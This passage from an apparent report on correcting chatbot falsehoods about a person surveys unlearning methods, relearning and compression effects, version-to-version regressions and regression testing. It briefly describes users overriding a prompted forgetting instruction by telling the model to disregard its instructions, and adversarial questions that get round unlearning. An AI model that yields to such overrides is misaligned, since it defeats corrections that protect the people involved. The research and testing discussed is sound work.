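Ordinary training lowers a quantity called the loss, L, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to each next token in the training text. Gradient ascent instead raises the loss on the forget set. If a model gives "fraudster" a probability of 0.9, the loss for that word is about 0.1, and if training pushes the probability down to 0.001, the loss rises to 6.9. The loss has no upper limit, so nothing stops the process from wrecking the model. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*,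 used gradient ascent alone to remove news articles, the model's scores fell to zero on forgotten and retained material alike. A common variant, gradient difference, therefore adds a penalty for damage elsewhere. It minimises

−L(forget set) + α × L(retain set)

where α sets how much the retained material counts.

The formula makes the old answer unlikely without specifying a new one. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that had learned the book title "Le Petit Sultan" and produced "Tensor Law" after gradient ascent. Similarly, a model trained to forget one accusation against Holt could produce another. Refusal training avoids this by fine-tuning the model to answer questions about the person with a reply such as "I do not know the answer."

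### Invented authors and famous people

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) tried to imitate the case of a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and a smaller model, Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs, then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors don't exist, the researchers knew exactly what the models had learned about them. They could also compare the results with the ideal, a model never trained on the forgotten authors.

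For each question about a forgotten author, the researchers divided the average probability of five wrong answers by the probability of a reworded right answer. They then used a statistical test to compare these ratios with the ideal model's. They call the test's p-value forget quality, and a low value means the two models are easy to tell apart. None of their four methods reached the usual threshold of 0.05 when the model had to forget two authors. With more authors to forget, the models that came close to the ideal were no longer usable. In one typical run, answers about the remaining invented authors got much worse, answers about real authors got somewhat worse, and general knowledge barely changed. This supports the earlier prediction that side effects are worst for people who resemble the target.

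Newer methods score much better. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 for two authors. This is limited evidence of forgetting, because two authors provide only 40 questions and a high p-value means only that the test found no difference. TOFU also requires the model to forget everything about a person. Maini and colleagues left for later work the task of forgetting a single fact, which is much closer to what Holt wants.

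*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on 200 of the most famous real people. The unlearning method receives only a name and the model, because developers can rarely find every document that taught a model about someone. The model generates text about the person, which becomes the forget set. The test has 13,131 questions about the 200 people and 11,379 about neighbouring facts. For example, a model that has unlearned Stephen King should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

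The table shows results for Llama 3 (8B), averaged over 100 people whom the model forgot one at a time. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how much of the correct answer appears in the model's answer. The "adversarial" questions are designed to get around the unlearning, for example by offering multiple choices or by describing the person and asking for the name.

| Method | Fill in the blank | Ordinary question | Adversarial question | Neighbouring facts |
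|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 90.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 79.0 |
| Refusal training | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 67.4 |
| Instruction in the prompt to act as if it had forgotten | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 55.7 |

Refusal training mostly taught the model not to answer questions, and had much less effect on its ability to complete a sentence with the same fact. A chatbot with this training might decline to answer "Who is Maria Holt?" but still write the false claim when someone asks it to finish a draft article about her.

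The instruction in the prompt did best on forgetting and worst on neighbouring facts. Its effect also depends on the model. On the smaller Phi-3, it lowered the combined forget score only from 51.8 to 36.0. Users can also override the instruction. In *DUET* (2026), a prompted model scored 4.5 on Harry Potter questions it was meant to avoid, but 37.6 when the user told it to disregard its instructions, close to the unrestricted model's score of about 40. Training the same refusals into the weights kept the score at 7.3.

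A developer who acts on many complaints may also damage the model. When Jin and colleagues made Llama 3 forget several people at once, gradient ascent began to ruin the model at 30 people, while refusal training was more stable.

Both test sets remain in regular use. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language models, and *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) uses TOFU and RWKU as its two representative tests. Some later test sets check whether a model can deduce a forgotten fact from what it still knows. One, Eval-DU, has 700 facts about 100 invented people and 48 logical rules for deducing one fact from others, according to *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026). In Holt's case, a model might forget the sentence "Maria Holt was convicted" but keep the equally false "the councillor for Harbour ward was convicted". It could then deduce that Holt was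 convicted from the true fact that she represents Harbour ward.

### Further training

Hu and colleagues tested whether harmless training can bring back forgotten facts. They made Phi-1.5 forget ten TOFU authors, then fine-tuned it on questions about the same authors, leaving out every question that mentioned a particular book. After light unlearning, the model produced the missing titles, including "Le Petit Sultan", in more than 70% of cases. It did so less often after more extensive unlearning. The researchers chose the extra data to provoke this effect, but the data in an ordinary update could be similar. New articles about Holt's council would mention her colleagues and the invoices, even if none repeated the false claim.

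Whether a forgotten link returns also depends on how strongly the model had learned it. In a simpler experiment, Hu and colleagues taught a model lists of first names in which "Anthony" was followed by "Mark" a set number of times, made it forget them, and then trained it on text that contained only "Anthony". The longest retraining brought "Mark" back in every test when the pair had occurred seven times, in 23% of tests when it had occurred three times, and in none when it had occurred once. If this carries over to people, a false link between Holt and fraud that many articles repeated is more likely to return than one that came from a single page.

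*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that the structure of sentences in later training data matters more than their topic. Forgotten answers came back mainly when the new data had the same sentence structure as the forget set, and rewriting the forget set in more varied forms largely prevented this. A developer who wants a model to unlearn a claim about Holt should therefore use many kinds of sentences in the forget set, for the same reason that varied documents seem to work better than a one-line edit.

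In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) made Llama 3 (8B) forget a set of facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. They used facts that can't be deduced from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, so the retraining could not have taught the model the answers to the test. For facts from pretraining, the model still recovered at least 88% of the accuracy of a model that had never unlearned anything, so the answers must still have been in the weights.

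Invented birthdays, which the researchers had added by fine-tuning, were easier to remove. After two of the three unlearning methods, retraining restored less than 35% of the model's original accuracy. A model that had never seen the birthdays could score up to 31% after the same retraining, so almost none of the removed information had come back. TOFU also adds its facts by fine-tuning, so it may overstate how well unlearning would work on a claim about Holt that a commercial model learned in pretraining. However, retraining on most of the forgotten facts is a much harsher test than a routine update.

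### Compression

Compressing a model through quantization can restore forgotten material without any new data. Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. When the unlearning method also penalized damage to the model's other abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After 4-bit quantization, they retained 83%. Quantization to 8 bits made little difference.

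The reason is rounding. A simple form of quantization replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of a step size Δ:

Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ), with Δ = (largest absolute weight)/2^(N−1)

where N is the number of bits. Suppose the largest weight is 200, so that the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. If unlearning changes a weight from 30 to 34, both values become 25 at 4 bits, and the change is gone. At 8 bits they become about 29.7 and 34.4, so the change survives. Unlearning methods make small changes on purpose, to avoid damaging the rest of the model, and this makes them easy to round away. The last section described similar losses in edited models.

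One way to help unlearning survive compression is to make larger changes to fewer weights. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) does this by confining the changes to LoRA adapters, and reports that more of the unlearning survives compression to 4 bits. But Hu and colleagues found that unlearning through LoRA made forgotten material easier to bring back by further training, so a fix protected against compression this way may be more vulnerable to the next update. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) proposes another method, MASC. On one measure of forgotten text, 4-bit compression raised the score of an older method, SimNPO, from 0 to 71, while MASC's stayed at about 1. On another measure, MASC's score rose by 9 points.

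Forgotten personal details may be less likely than news and novels to return when a model is compressed. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that compressing a model by quantization restored very little forgotten data such as addresses and social insurance numbers. The paper suggests that one person's details are largely separate from another's in the model, unlike general knowledge. The details could still be recovered from the scores the model gives to possible next words, which people using a chatbot through its website don't see.

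### Training a fresh model on the old one's answers

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) make the most promising claim of lasting removal in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They first trained a model to imitate the outputs of an ideal model that had never seen the unwanted data. The imitation was almost perfect, but when they trained both models on the unwanted data, the imitator learned it much faster. Two models can therefore give nearly the same answers while only one still holds the unwanted data.

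They then used this kind of imitation, called distillation, to train a student model that started from random weights. The student learned only from an unlearned model's outputs and did not inherit its weights, so it had no hidden knowledge to recover. In some tests, it relearned the unwanted material almost as slowly as a model trained from scratch on filtered data. A variant called UNDO needs less computing. It mixes the unlearned model's weights with random noise instead of discarding them, then repairs the damage by distillation. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as full retraining did, using 60–80% as much computing.

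Most of these tests used small models, with 100 million weights in the language experiments, and removed whole abilities, such as reading Korean or multiplying numbers. None involved a fact about a person. The method also costs far too much to use for one complaint. But companies already distil large models into cheaper ones, and they could apply all pending removals just before doing so.

Distillation might carry a correction into a new model in the same way. A student model should learn that Holt reported the fraud if the training text includes questions about her and the teacher model's answers include that fact. If the text never mentions her, the student may learn neither the false claim nor the correction, and guess instead. None of these studies tested this.

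In tests on TOFU, the method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted relearning better than gradient ascent and refusal training, but not as well as retraining.

### Removing data and suppressing answers

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue that people use "unlearning" both for removing the influence of particular training data from a model and for suppressing particular content in its output. Achieving one goal does not guarantee the other.

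Suppression can leave the data's influence in the weights, as the experiments on relearning confirm. It may also require the developer to keep the information, since a filter has to recognise what it blocks. Removing the data, by contrast, may not stop the model from producing it. After a developer deletes a phone number from the training data and retrains the model, the model may still generate that number from general patterns in phone numbers. An image generator trained without unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse could still draw something very like him, because its training data included people's holiday photos. Deciding what to remove is also hard. Deleting every document that mentions Holt would remove council minutes about other people, while deleting only articles about her would leave many references to her elsewhere.

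Someone in Holt's position could reply that suppression is all she needs. Bogen and colleagues themselves cite a 2019 ruling in which the EU's highest court required Google to keep certain links out of search results in Europe, but not necessarily to delete the underlying information. Deeb and Roger also accept that safety does not strictly require removal.

The reply is stronger for a false claim than for a secret. If a model has memorised someone's home address, one determined person who extracts it can do serious harm. The false claim harms Holt when ordinary residents read that she is a fraudster and believe it. Someone who works hard to make a model repeat the claim learns nothing true about her. Many of the attacks in the unlearning literature therefore test for more thorough forgetting than her case requires.

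But suppression has to keep working in ordinary use, and the tests may not show whether it does. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) warns that passing a benchmark is weak evidence about whether the same information is accessible in other ways, such as in another language. An ordinary update or a compressed copy of the model could bring back the old claim about Holt without anyone trying to extract it.

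### When there is nothing to forget

All these experiments start with something the model has learned from text. Jin and colleagues kept only questions that Llama 3 could already answer correctly. A made-up claim about Maria Holt may not come from any training document, in which case the forget set is empty.

The usual definitions of success don't work in that case. Deeb and Roger count a fact as removed if the weights would be the same had the fact been different. If no training document mentions whether Holt has a criminal record, the weights meet this condition from the start, even while the chatbot calls her a fraudster. An unlearned model could also perfectly match the ideal, a retrained model, and still defame her, because the retrained model could make the same guess.

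Tests can also mislead if the model never learned the personal details it is supposed to forget. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) found that this was often the case in tests for models that handle both images and text. A low score after unlearning is no evidence that the method worked if the score was already low before. Likewise, a developer needs to know how often the model made the claim about Holt before a correction to tell whether the correction worked.

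The developer can still train against the model's own false statements, as RWKU does when it uses text written by the model. In RWKU, this text worked about as well as Wikipedia articles for forgetting and did less damage to neighbouring facts, with a score of 79 compared with 68. But the model had learned real facts about those celebrities, so its text was fairly consistent. If the model generates a different crime for Holt each time, training against ten of its answers may not prevent the eleventh. Refusal training suits guesses better because it teaches one response to all questions about her. But to correct the record, the developer has to add something true. Bogen and colleagues suggest that a legal duty to correct data could mean replacing the wrong data and retraining. When the claim was a guess, however, there is no wrong entry to replace, so someone has to write the missing document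 about Holt.

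## Comparisons of successive model versions

Nobody seems to have published a study that follows corrected false claims about named people from one model release to the next. The closest evidence comes from researchers who gave successive versions of a model the same exam questions, coding problems or requests for facts. It shows how much answers change between versions when the developer isn't trying to preserve any particular answer.

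### What a new version inherits

A version fine-tuned from the corrected model may keep part of a weight edit, but one trained from scratch keeps none of it. Unless the developer has also corrected the training data or made a fix outside the model, that new version may repeat the error about Holt.

Users usually can't tell how a company produced a new version. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a commentary on an early study of changes between versions, explains that pretraining a large model takes months, while companies fine-tune regularly because it is much cheaper. Most changes that users notice from month to month are therefore probably due to fine-tuning.

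### Right answers that turn wrong

Imagine that an old version answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one answers 930. The average has improved from 90% to 93%, but the individual answers could have changed like this:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 |

The 30 answers that turned wrong are negative flips. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced the negative flip rate to count them:

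negative flip rate = negative flips ÷ all questions = 30/1,000 = 3%

Some later papers divide by the 900 answers the old version got right, which gives 3.3%. The two figures differ much more when the old version does badly.

If the new version inherits Holt's correction, the top row describes her risk. If the correction was a weight edit and the developer trains the new version from scratch, the bottom row is more relevant, because the new model never had the correction. It may then repeat the error that the old model made before the correction. In the example, 40 of the 100 old errors remain.

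Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier trained on the same images from different random starting weights. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, but they disagreed on 10.4% of images. Replacing one with the other would therefore cause negative flips on about 5.2% of images, so retraining can lose correct answers even when the data is identical.

### Training a new version to keep old answers

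The same paper proposed a way to reduce these losses, called focal distillation. Ordinary training pushes the new model towards the right answers. Focal distillation adds a penalty for departing from the old model's output, and makes it heavier where the old model was right:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × sum of (α + βr) × distance between the two models' outputs

For each training example, r is 1 if the old model got it right and 0 if it didn't, and λ, α and β set the strength of the penalty. In a test with a small network, the penalty cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% and barely changed accuracy. Averaging the outputs of many networks cut the rate to 1.70%, but the combined system had about 16 times as many weights.

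In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to language models. They fine-tuned Llama 1 and Llama 2 with LoRA adapters for HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage. Accuracy was almost the same (72.7% and 72.9%), but 10.3% of all answers changed from right to wrong from Llama 1 to Llama 2. They then trained the new adapter further, pushing it towards the old model's prediction wherever it predicted the wrong next word and towards the new model's prediction elsewhere. These negative flips fell by 41%, to 6.1%.

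Part of that gain came from accuracy rising to 79.5%, since a model with fewer errors also has fewer negative flips. To correct for this, one can divide the actual number of flips by the number expected if the two versions' errors were unrelated, as Yan and colleagues also do. By that measure, MUSCLE reduced flips by only about a fifth. The method did little when the new model was already much better than the old one, and in one such case flips rose slightly.

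These methods could help preserve Holt's correction if the training material covered her, but the developer would have to take the old answers from the corrected system. If a filter or a line in the system prompt had been hiding the false claim, copying the old model's raw output could teach the new model to call her a fraudster. Echterhoff and colleagues mention that their method might similarly transfer the old model's biases, but they did not test for this.

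Another approach is to keep the old model running and choose between the two versions for each question, as *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) notes in a short review. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In three trials, this repaired 27% to 31% of the negative flips, but it clearly improved overall accuracy in only one, because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly.

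### How much open models change

Sheng and Lu compared five pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. On MMLU-Pro, a hard exam-style test with up to ten options per question, the new version got 25% to 29% of the questions wrong that the old version had answered correctly. For instance, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, while Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

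Lucky guesses could explain much of this loss. Llama 3 got only 32% of the questions right. A model that knew 24% of the answers and guessed blindly at the rest would score the same. About a quarter of its right answers would be lucky guesses, and most of those would become wrong in any new version. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where guessing rarely works, the loss ranged from 2.6% to 23.6%.

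The MMLU-Pro figures also imply that the new version correctly answered only 13% to 30% of the questions the old version got wrong. Its answers to the rest were still wrong, but could differ from the old version's.

The MMLU-Pro questions that the old model answered correctly and the new one got wrong tended to be those on which the old model had little confidence. This is mildly encouraging for corrections that a model has learned thoroughly from many documents. It is less encouraging for one-line edits, because edited facts in the fine-tuning experiments were not protected even when the model gave them a very high probability.

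One answer per question is a poor guide to what a model has lost. In *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026), each version answered 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times:

| Update | Average accuracy | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 37.0% → 38.6% | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5 to 3 | 44.9% → 47.7% | 15.3% | 12.7% |

"Reliably" is slightly too strong, because for Llama a change of two answers in ten was enough to count as reliable, and chance alone can produce that. But half of the changes counted as reliable were of five answers or more. When Cacioli instead compared the Llama versions on a single answer per question, the comparison missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes, and 83 of the 329 changes it found were not reliable. Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law, so experience with one company's updates is little help in predicting in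 which subjects another company's models will get worse.

The prompt also affects how many correct answers a new version loses. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) had models judge whether documents were relevant to a search. With one prompt, GPT-5 Mini got wrong 28.0% of the judgements that GPT-4o Mini had got right, but with another it got 11.5% wrong. The paper also considers customers who go back to an older model because its price has fallen. Moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 lost 6.7% of the correct judgements, and moving back lost 21.8%. A customer who goes back to a cheaper model may also be using one that predates Holt's correction.

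Some evidence suggests that newer models can be less truthful than their predecessors. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that measures whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.1 percentage points per generation, but the whole decline came from the step from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, where accuracy fell from 51.3% to 24.7%. Across the other seven steps, it rose slightly on average. The study also cut off every answer at 64 tokens, even when the prompt encouraged step-by-step reasoning, so a model could have lost points merely by becoming wordier.

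### Commercial models

A similar problem affected the best-known study of deployed models, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. On questions that required combining several facts, GPT-4 improved and GPT-3.5 got worse.

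*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the code test had measured formatting. The June version of GPT-4 added text around its programs, and the test failed any answer that wouldn't run as written, without checking whether the code itself was correct. The mathematics test had also used only prime numbers. The critics tried composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but its underlying ability had not.

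The later version of the study includes 500 composite numbers, and the 84.0% and 51.1% come from that balanced test. Chen and colleagues included numbers with small factors, which the critics had left out, and the March version could often recognise these as composite. So there seems to have been a real loss, probably because the June version had mostly stopped writing out its reasoning. The average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. The distinction between ability and behaviour hardly matters for someone in Holt's position, since residents read only what the chatbot writes.

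A commercial model can also change without a new name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. Between the tests, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a hosted model's behaviour changed between June and August although its identifier stayed the same. The model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June and in all runs in the later configuration. It also began to refuse two questions it had answered before. One measure of its bias halved while a related one didn't move, so an average could have hidden the change. Similarly, a developer could find its product stable overall and miss a change in what it says about one councillor.

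Even if the developer keeps an instruction unchanged, it may affect a new model differently. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), two versions of Claude Opus judged the same 24 research papers. Replacing a long system prompt with one line reduced Opus 4.6's acceptance rate to 57% but changed none of Opus 5.5's ratings. The models were making judgements, and a plain factual statement that Holt reported the fraud should be easier to follow, but the developer still can't assume that it will work as before.

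### How the error can return

The simplest way a corrected claim can return is if the page it came from is still online when the developer next collects training data.

The old model may also have added to the problem, since residents may have posted its answer about Holt on a forum and a website may have used it in a profile of her. Her complaint creates more such text, because people who report a false claim usually repeat it. For example, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, restates the claim that Robby Starbuck accuses Meta's AI of making about him. Articles like this make clear that the person denies the claim, but they also put the name and the accusation side by side. In the editing experiments, negated statements often strengthened the association they denied. Training on whole articles may be safer than a one-line edit because they provide more context, but accurate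 coverage of Holt's complaint could still reinforce the false claim as well as correct it.

Third, the developer may train the new model on text written by the old one. As with MUSCLE, the result depends on where the correction was made. The text would reflect a successful edit to the old model's weights, but not a filter applied only to the public chatbot. It is unclear how often either kind of recycled text brings back a claim about a person.

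The error can also return without any text that states it, because two models may make the same mistake if they have the same gap in their training data. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) studied names that models invented when writing code in the programming language Rust. Of the invented module names, 55% occurred in more than one model, compared with 25% of other invented names. The paper suggests that the module errors come from incomplete training data, which confuses different models in similar ways.

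*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) identifies another shared cause. Models can give confident but false answers based on statistical associations, such as between a surname and a region or profession. The paper found such errors in many leading open and commercial models. Articles about Holt similarly link her name with fraud, so a retrained model could make the same accusation independently.

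*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Models shared wrong answers more often if they came from the same developer, had the same base architecture or were individually accurate. A company's new model is therefore more likely than a competitor's to repeat the mistakes of the company's old one, and better average accuracy doesn't rule this out.

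Forecasting provides weaker evidence. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. But forecasters who all make sensible predictions will all be wrong when something surprising happens, so some of this correlation doesn't come from shared false beliefs.

Models can also get the same question wrong in different ways. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, none gave the right title or year. A retrained model could likewise replace the false claim that Holt was convicted with a different false claim.

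### Why a newer model may drop the error

A newer model may simply say less than an older one. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) asked models to state facts about subjects with Wikipedia articles, and checked the statements against those articles and other web pages. It also compared nine OpenAI models on 200 subjects. A score combining accuracy and coverage rose from 0.19 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.51 for GPT-5.5, but dipped sharply at GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was the most accurate of the nine, with sources supporting 86% of its statements, but it mentioned only 17% of the facts in the reference material. Versions after GPT-5.2 said more and were somewhat less accurate.

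This pattern makes it risky to conclude that a claim is gone because one release doesn't repeat it. A model that gives few details about people might leave out the story about Holt's conviction, and a successor that gives more might include it again, even if neither has learned anything new about her.

People were the hardest of ten kinds of subject for all three models that Giordano and Razniewski tested by subject. The results for 100 people were:

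| Model | Statements supported | Statements contradicted | Neither | Reference facts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.1% | 5.0% | 25.9% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 28.7% | 9.9% | 61.4% | 12.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40.5% | 20.8% | 38.7% | 2.2% |

Across all subject types, the share of contradicted statements ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5 Mini to 18.2% for Llama 4 Scout. It was 2.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 5.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. The tests took place in September and October 2026, so newer models from the leading companies may do better.

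The contradicted share is the closest of these figures to a rate of false statements, but it probably understates the danger for someone like Holt. Web pages often give a person's birth date, so a wrong one is easy to contradict. Hardly any page states that a person has no criminal record, so an invented conviction would usually fall under "neither". Everyone in the test also had a substantial Wikipedia article, while most people who complain about a chatbot are probably less well documented.

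The number of statements a model produces can change even within one version. When Giordano and Razniewski raised Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning effort from low to high, its coverage of the reference facts rose from 17% to 31%. The share of supported statements fell from 71% to 54%, while the share of contradicted statements stayed at about 5%. Because the total number of statements grew, a user would see more false ones.

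Some developers now train or test models for caution about private people. Before releasing the open model *Apertus 1.5* (2026), its developers asked it about real private individuals and tried to get it to describe a lawsuit that never happened. It refused most of the requests about individuals, and its other answers either carried disclaimers or didn't clearly point to a real person. It almost always rejected the premise of the lawsuit, except in a language with little training data. A model that makes no false accusation against Holt in English could therefore still make one in a language with less training data.

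Cautious models can also withhold correct answers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* describes a way to limit this in models that answer questions about images. The method leaves the answering model unchanged and adds a separate veto that can only replace an answer with a refusal. The researchers set the veto's threshold by checking how many originally correct answers it would block. For corrections, the advantage is that the veto can't introduce a new false claim, though it might suppress the true one.

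Finally, a new version may search the web before it answers, as ChatGPT did when it stopped falsely calling Arve Hjalmar Holmen a murderer. But Kalai and colleagues argue that their explanation of why models make things up also applies to models that search. Another company that builds a chatbot on the same model may also leave search out.

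## Regression tests for corrected claims

Average scores can't show whether a new version has kept Maria Holt's correction, so the developer has to test the correction itself. Software companies do something similar with bugs. After fixing a bug, a programmer writes a small test that reproduces it, checks that the test fails on the old program and passes on the new one, and adds it to a test suite that the company runs before every release. Programmers call this a regression test because to regress is to return to an earlier and usually worse state, as the textbook chapter *Test Selection, Minimization, and Prioritization for Regression Testing* explains.

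A chatbot developer could treat complaints in the same way. It would keep a correction register, a list of accepted corrections with prompts to test each one, and run those prompts before every release. But a chatbot's answers vary, people can ask about Holt in countless ways, and a person or program has to decide whether each answer repeats the accusation. A test for Holt therefore has to be much larger than a test for an ordinary bug.

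### Choosing which tests to run

The simplest policy is to run every test after every change, but test suites grow. Google runs more than 100 million tests a day, according to a survey by Lou et al. *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation*, by Yoo and Harman, describes the main ways to save effort. Minimisation permanently removes redundant tests. Selection picks the tests relevant to the changed parts of the program. Prioritisation starts with the tests most likely to find faults, in case time runs out.

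Selection would help a chatbot developer only when a change affects one part of the product. For example, if the developer changes only the web search, it can skip the tests that run with search off. Retraining changes every weight, so the developer can't safely skip the tests for any correction. Minimisation is also risky, because two wordings that get the same answer from this version may get different answers from the next. Prioritisation suits a register best. The developer could first test corrections that involve accusations of serious crimes and corrections that have failed before.

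Tests also go out of date. If Holt leaves the council, a test that checks for the word "councillor" will fail a correct answer, so someone has to review the facts in the register from time to time.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed test suite, built partly from past failures, whenever the model version, prompt templates, search ranking or underlying documents change. Fine-tuning and compression should also trigger a rerun, because they erased many edits in the experiments described earlier. *ReCatcher* (2025), which compares code-writing models, found new errors after fine-tuning, model merging and new releases.

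A product can change by accident. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites an Anthropic report on three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, including routing errors in up to 16% of requests. The developer should therefore also run the register at regular intervals when nothing is supposed to have changed.

### When the same test passes and fails

Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (Rasheed, Tahir and colleagues, 2022) reviews 651 articles and reports that flaky tests make testing less effective and delay releases. In *Understanding Flaky Tests* (2019), 79% of 121 developers called them a moderate to serious problem. Programmers usually treat flakiness as a defect and try to remove it, but Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *AgentAssay* that people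 who test AI systems should accept randomness as a normal property of the product. This view is right for Holt's case, because if her test fails once in fifty runs, about one resident in fifty will read that she is a fraudster.

A tester who sets the model's temperature to zero to avoid the problem can miss an accusation that appears only occasionally. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. *GYROval* (2026) cites a similar warning by Miller, who gives an example in which lowering the temperature to zero raised a model's expected score from 2/3 to 3/4.

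A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at this setting. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses differed because the number of requests the server handled at once varied, which changed the order in which it added numbers and therefore the rounding. The model's answer about Holt could therefore depend on how busy the server is. The developer should test her correction at the product's normal settings, on servers that run the way the public ones do.

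### Single answers, groups and averages

In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) examined how often correct answers become wrong after a model update. They asked five versions of GPT-3.5 to label comments as toxic or not, using four prompts, and treated each pair of versions as a possible update. On average, 10.9% of labels changed from right to wrong. Even when overall accuracy improved, at least one correct label became wrong 87.9% of the time. The model's confidence did not reliably predict these changes from right to wrong, because 63.8% of them were on comments that the model gave the same label in all 20 repeated runs.

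Ma and colleagues conclude that treating every example as its own regression test is impractical, since some will always fail, and that an overall average is too coarse. They recommend testing groups of related examples, called slices, and failing a slice when its score changes by more than a set amount. In their data from the programming site GitHub, toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the examples but 90% of the losses, a pattern that an overall average would hide.

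A slice can still hide one person's failed correction. If the developer grouped all corrections about local politicians, the group could pass at 99% while Holt's correction failed completely. It would be better to make her own prompts a slice, so that one odd answer among hundreds doesn't decide the result, but other people's results can't hide a real relapse. Grouping people is still useful for finding causes. If most of the corrections that depend on the output filter fail together, the developer has probably left the filter out of the new version.

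*Prompt Migration* (2025) reports what happened when the software company Tursio tested its search product with newer models. Every test in its large suite passed with GPT-4-32k, compared with 98% with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. These tests concerned database searches, but the same rates in a register of 1,000 people would mean 20 to 27 failed corrections.

### Checking that related answers agree

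Metamorphic testing can find errors even when the tester doesn't know the right answer. It relies on metamorphic relations, which Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic Testing*, define as necessary properties that connect several inputs with their expected outputs. For example, a program that squares numbers must give the same result for 7 and −7, so a difference reveals a fault to someone who has no idea what 7² is. For a chatbot f and two questions x₁ and x₂, one such relation is:

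x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁ ⇒ f(x₂) means the same as f(x₁)

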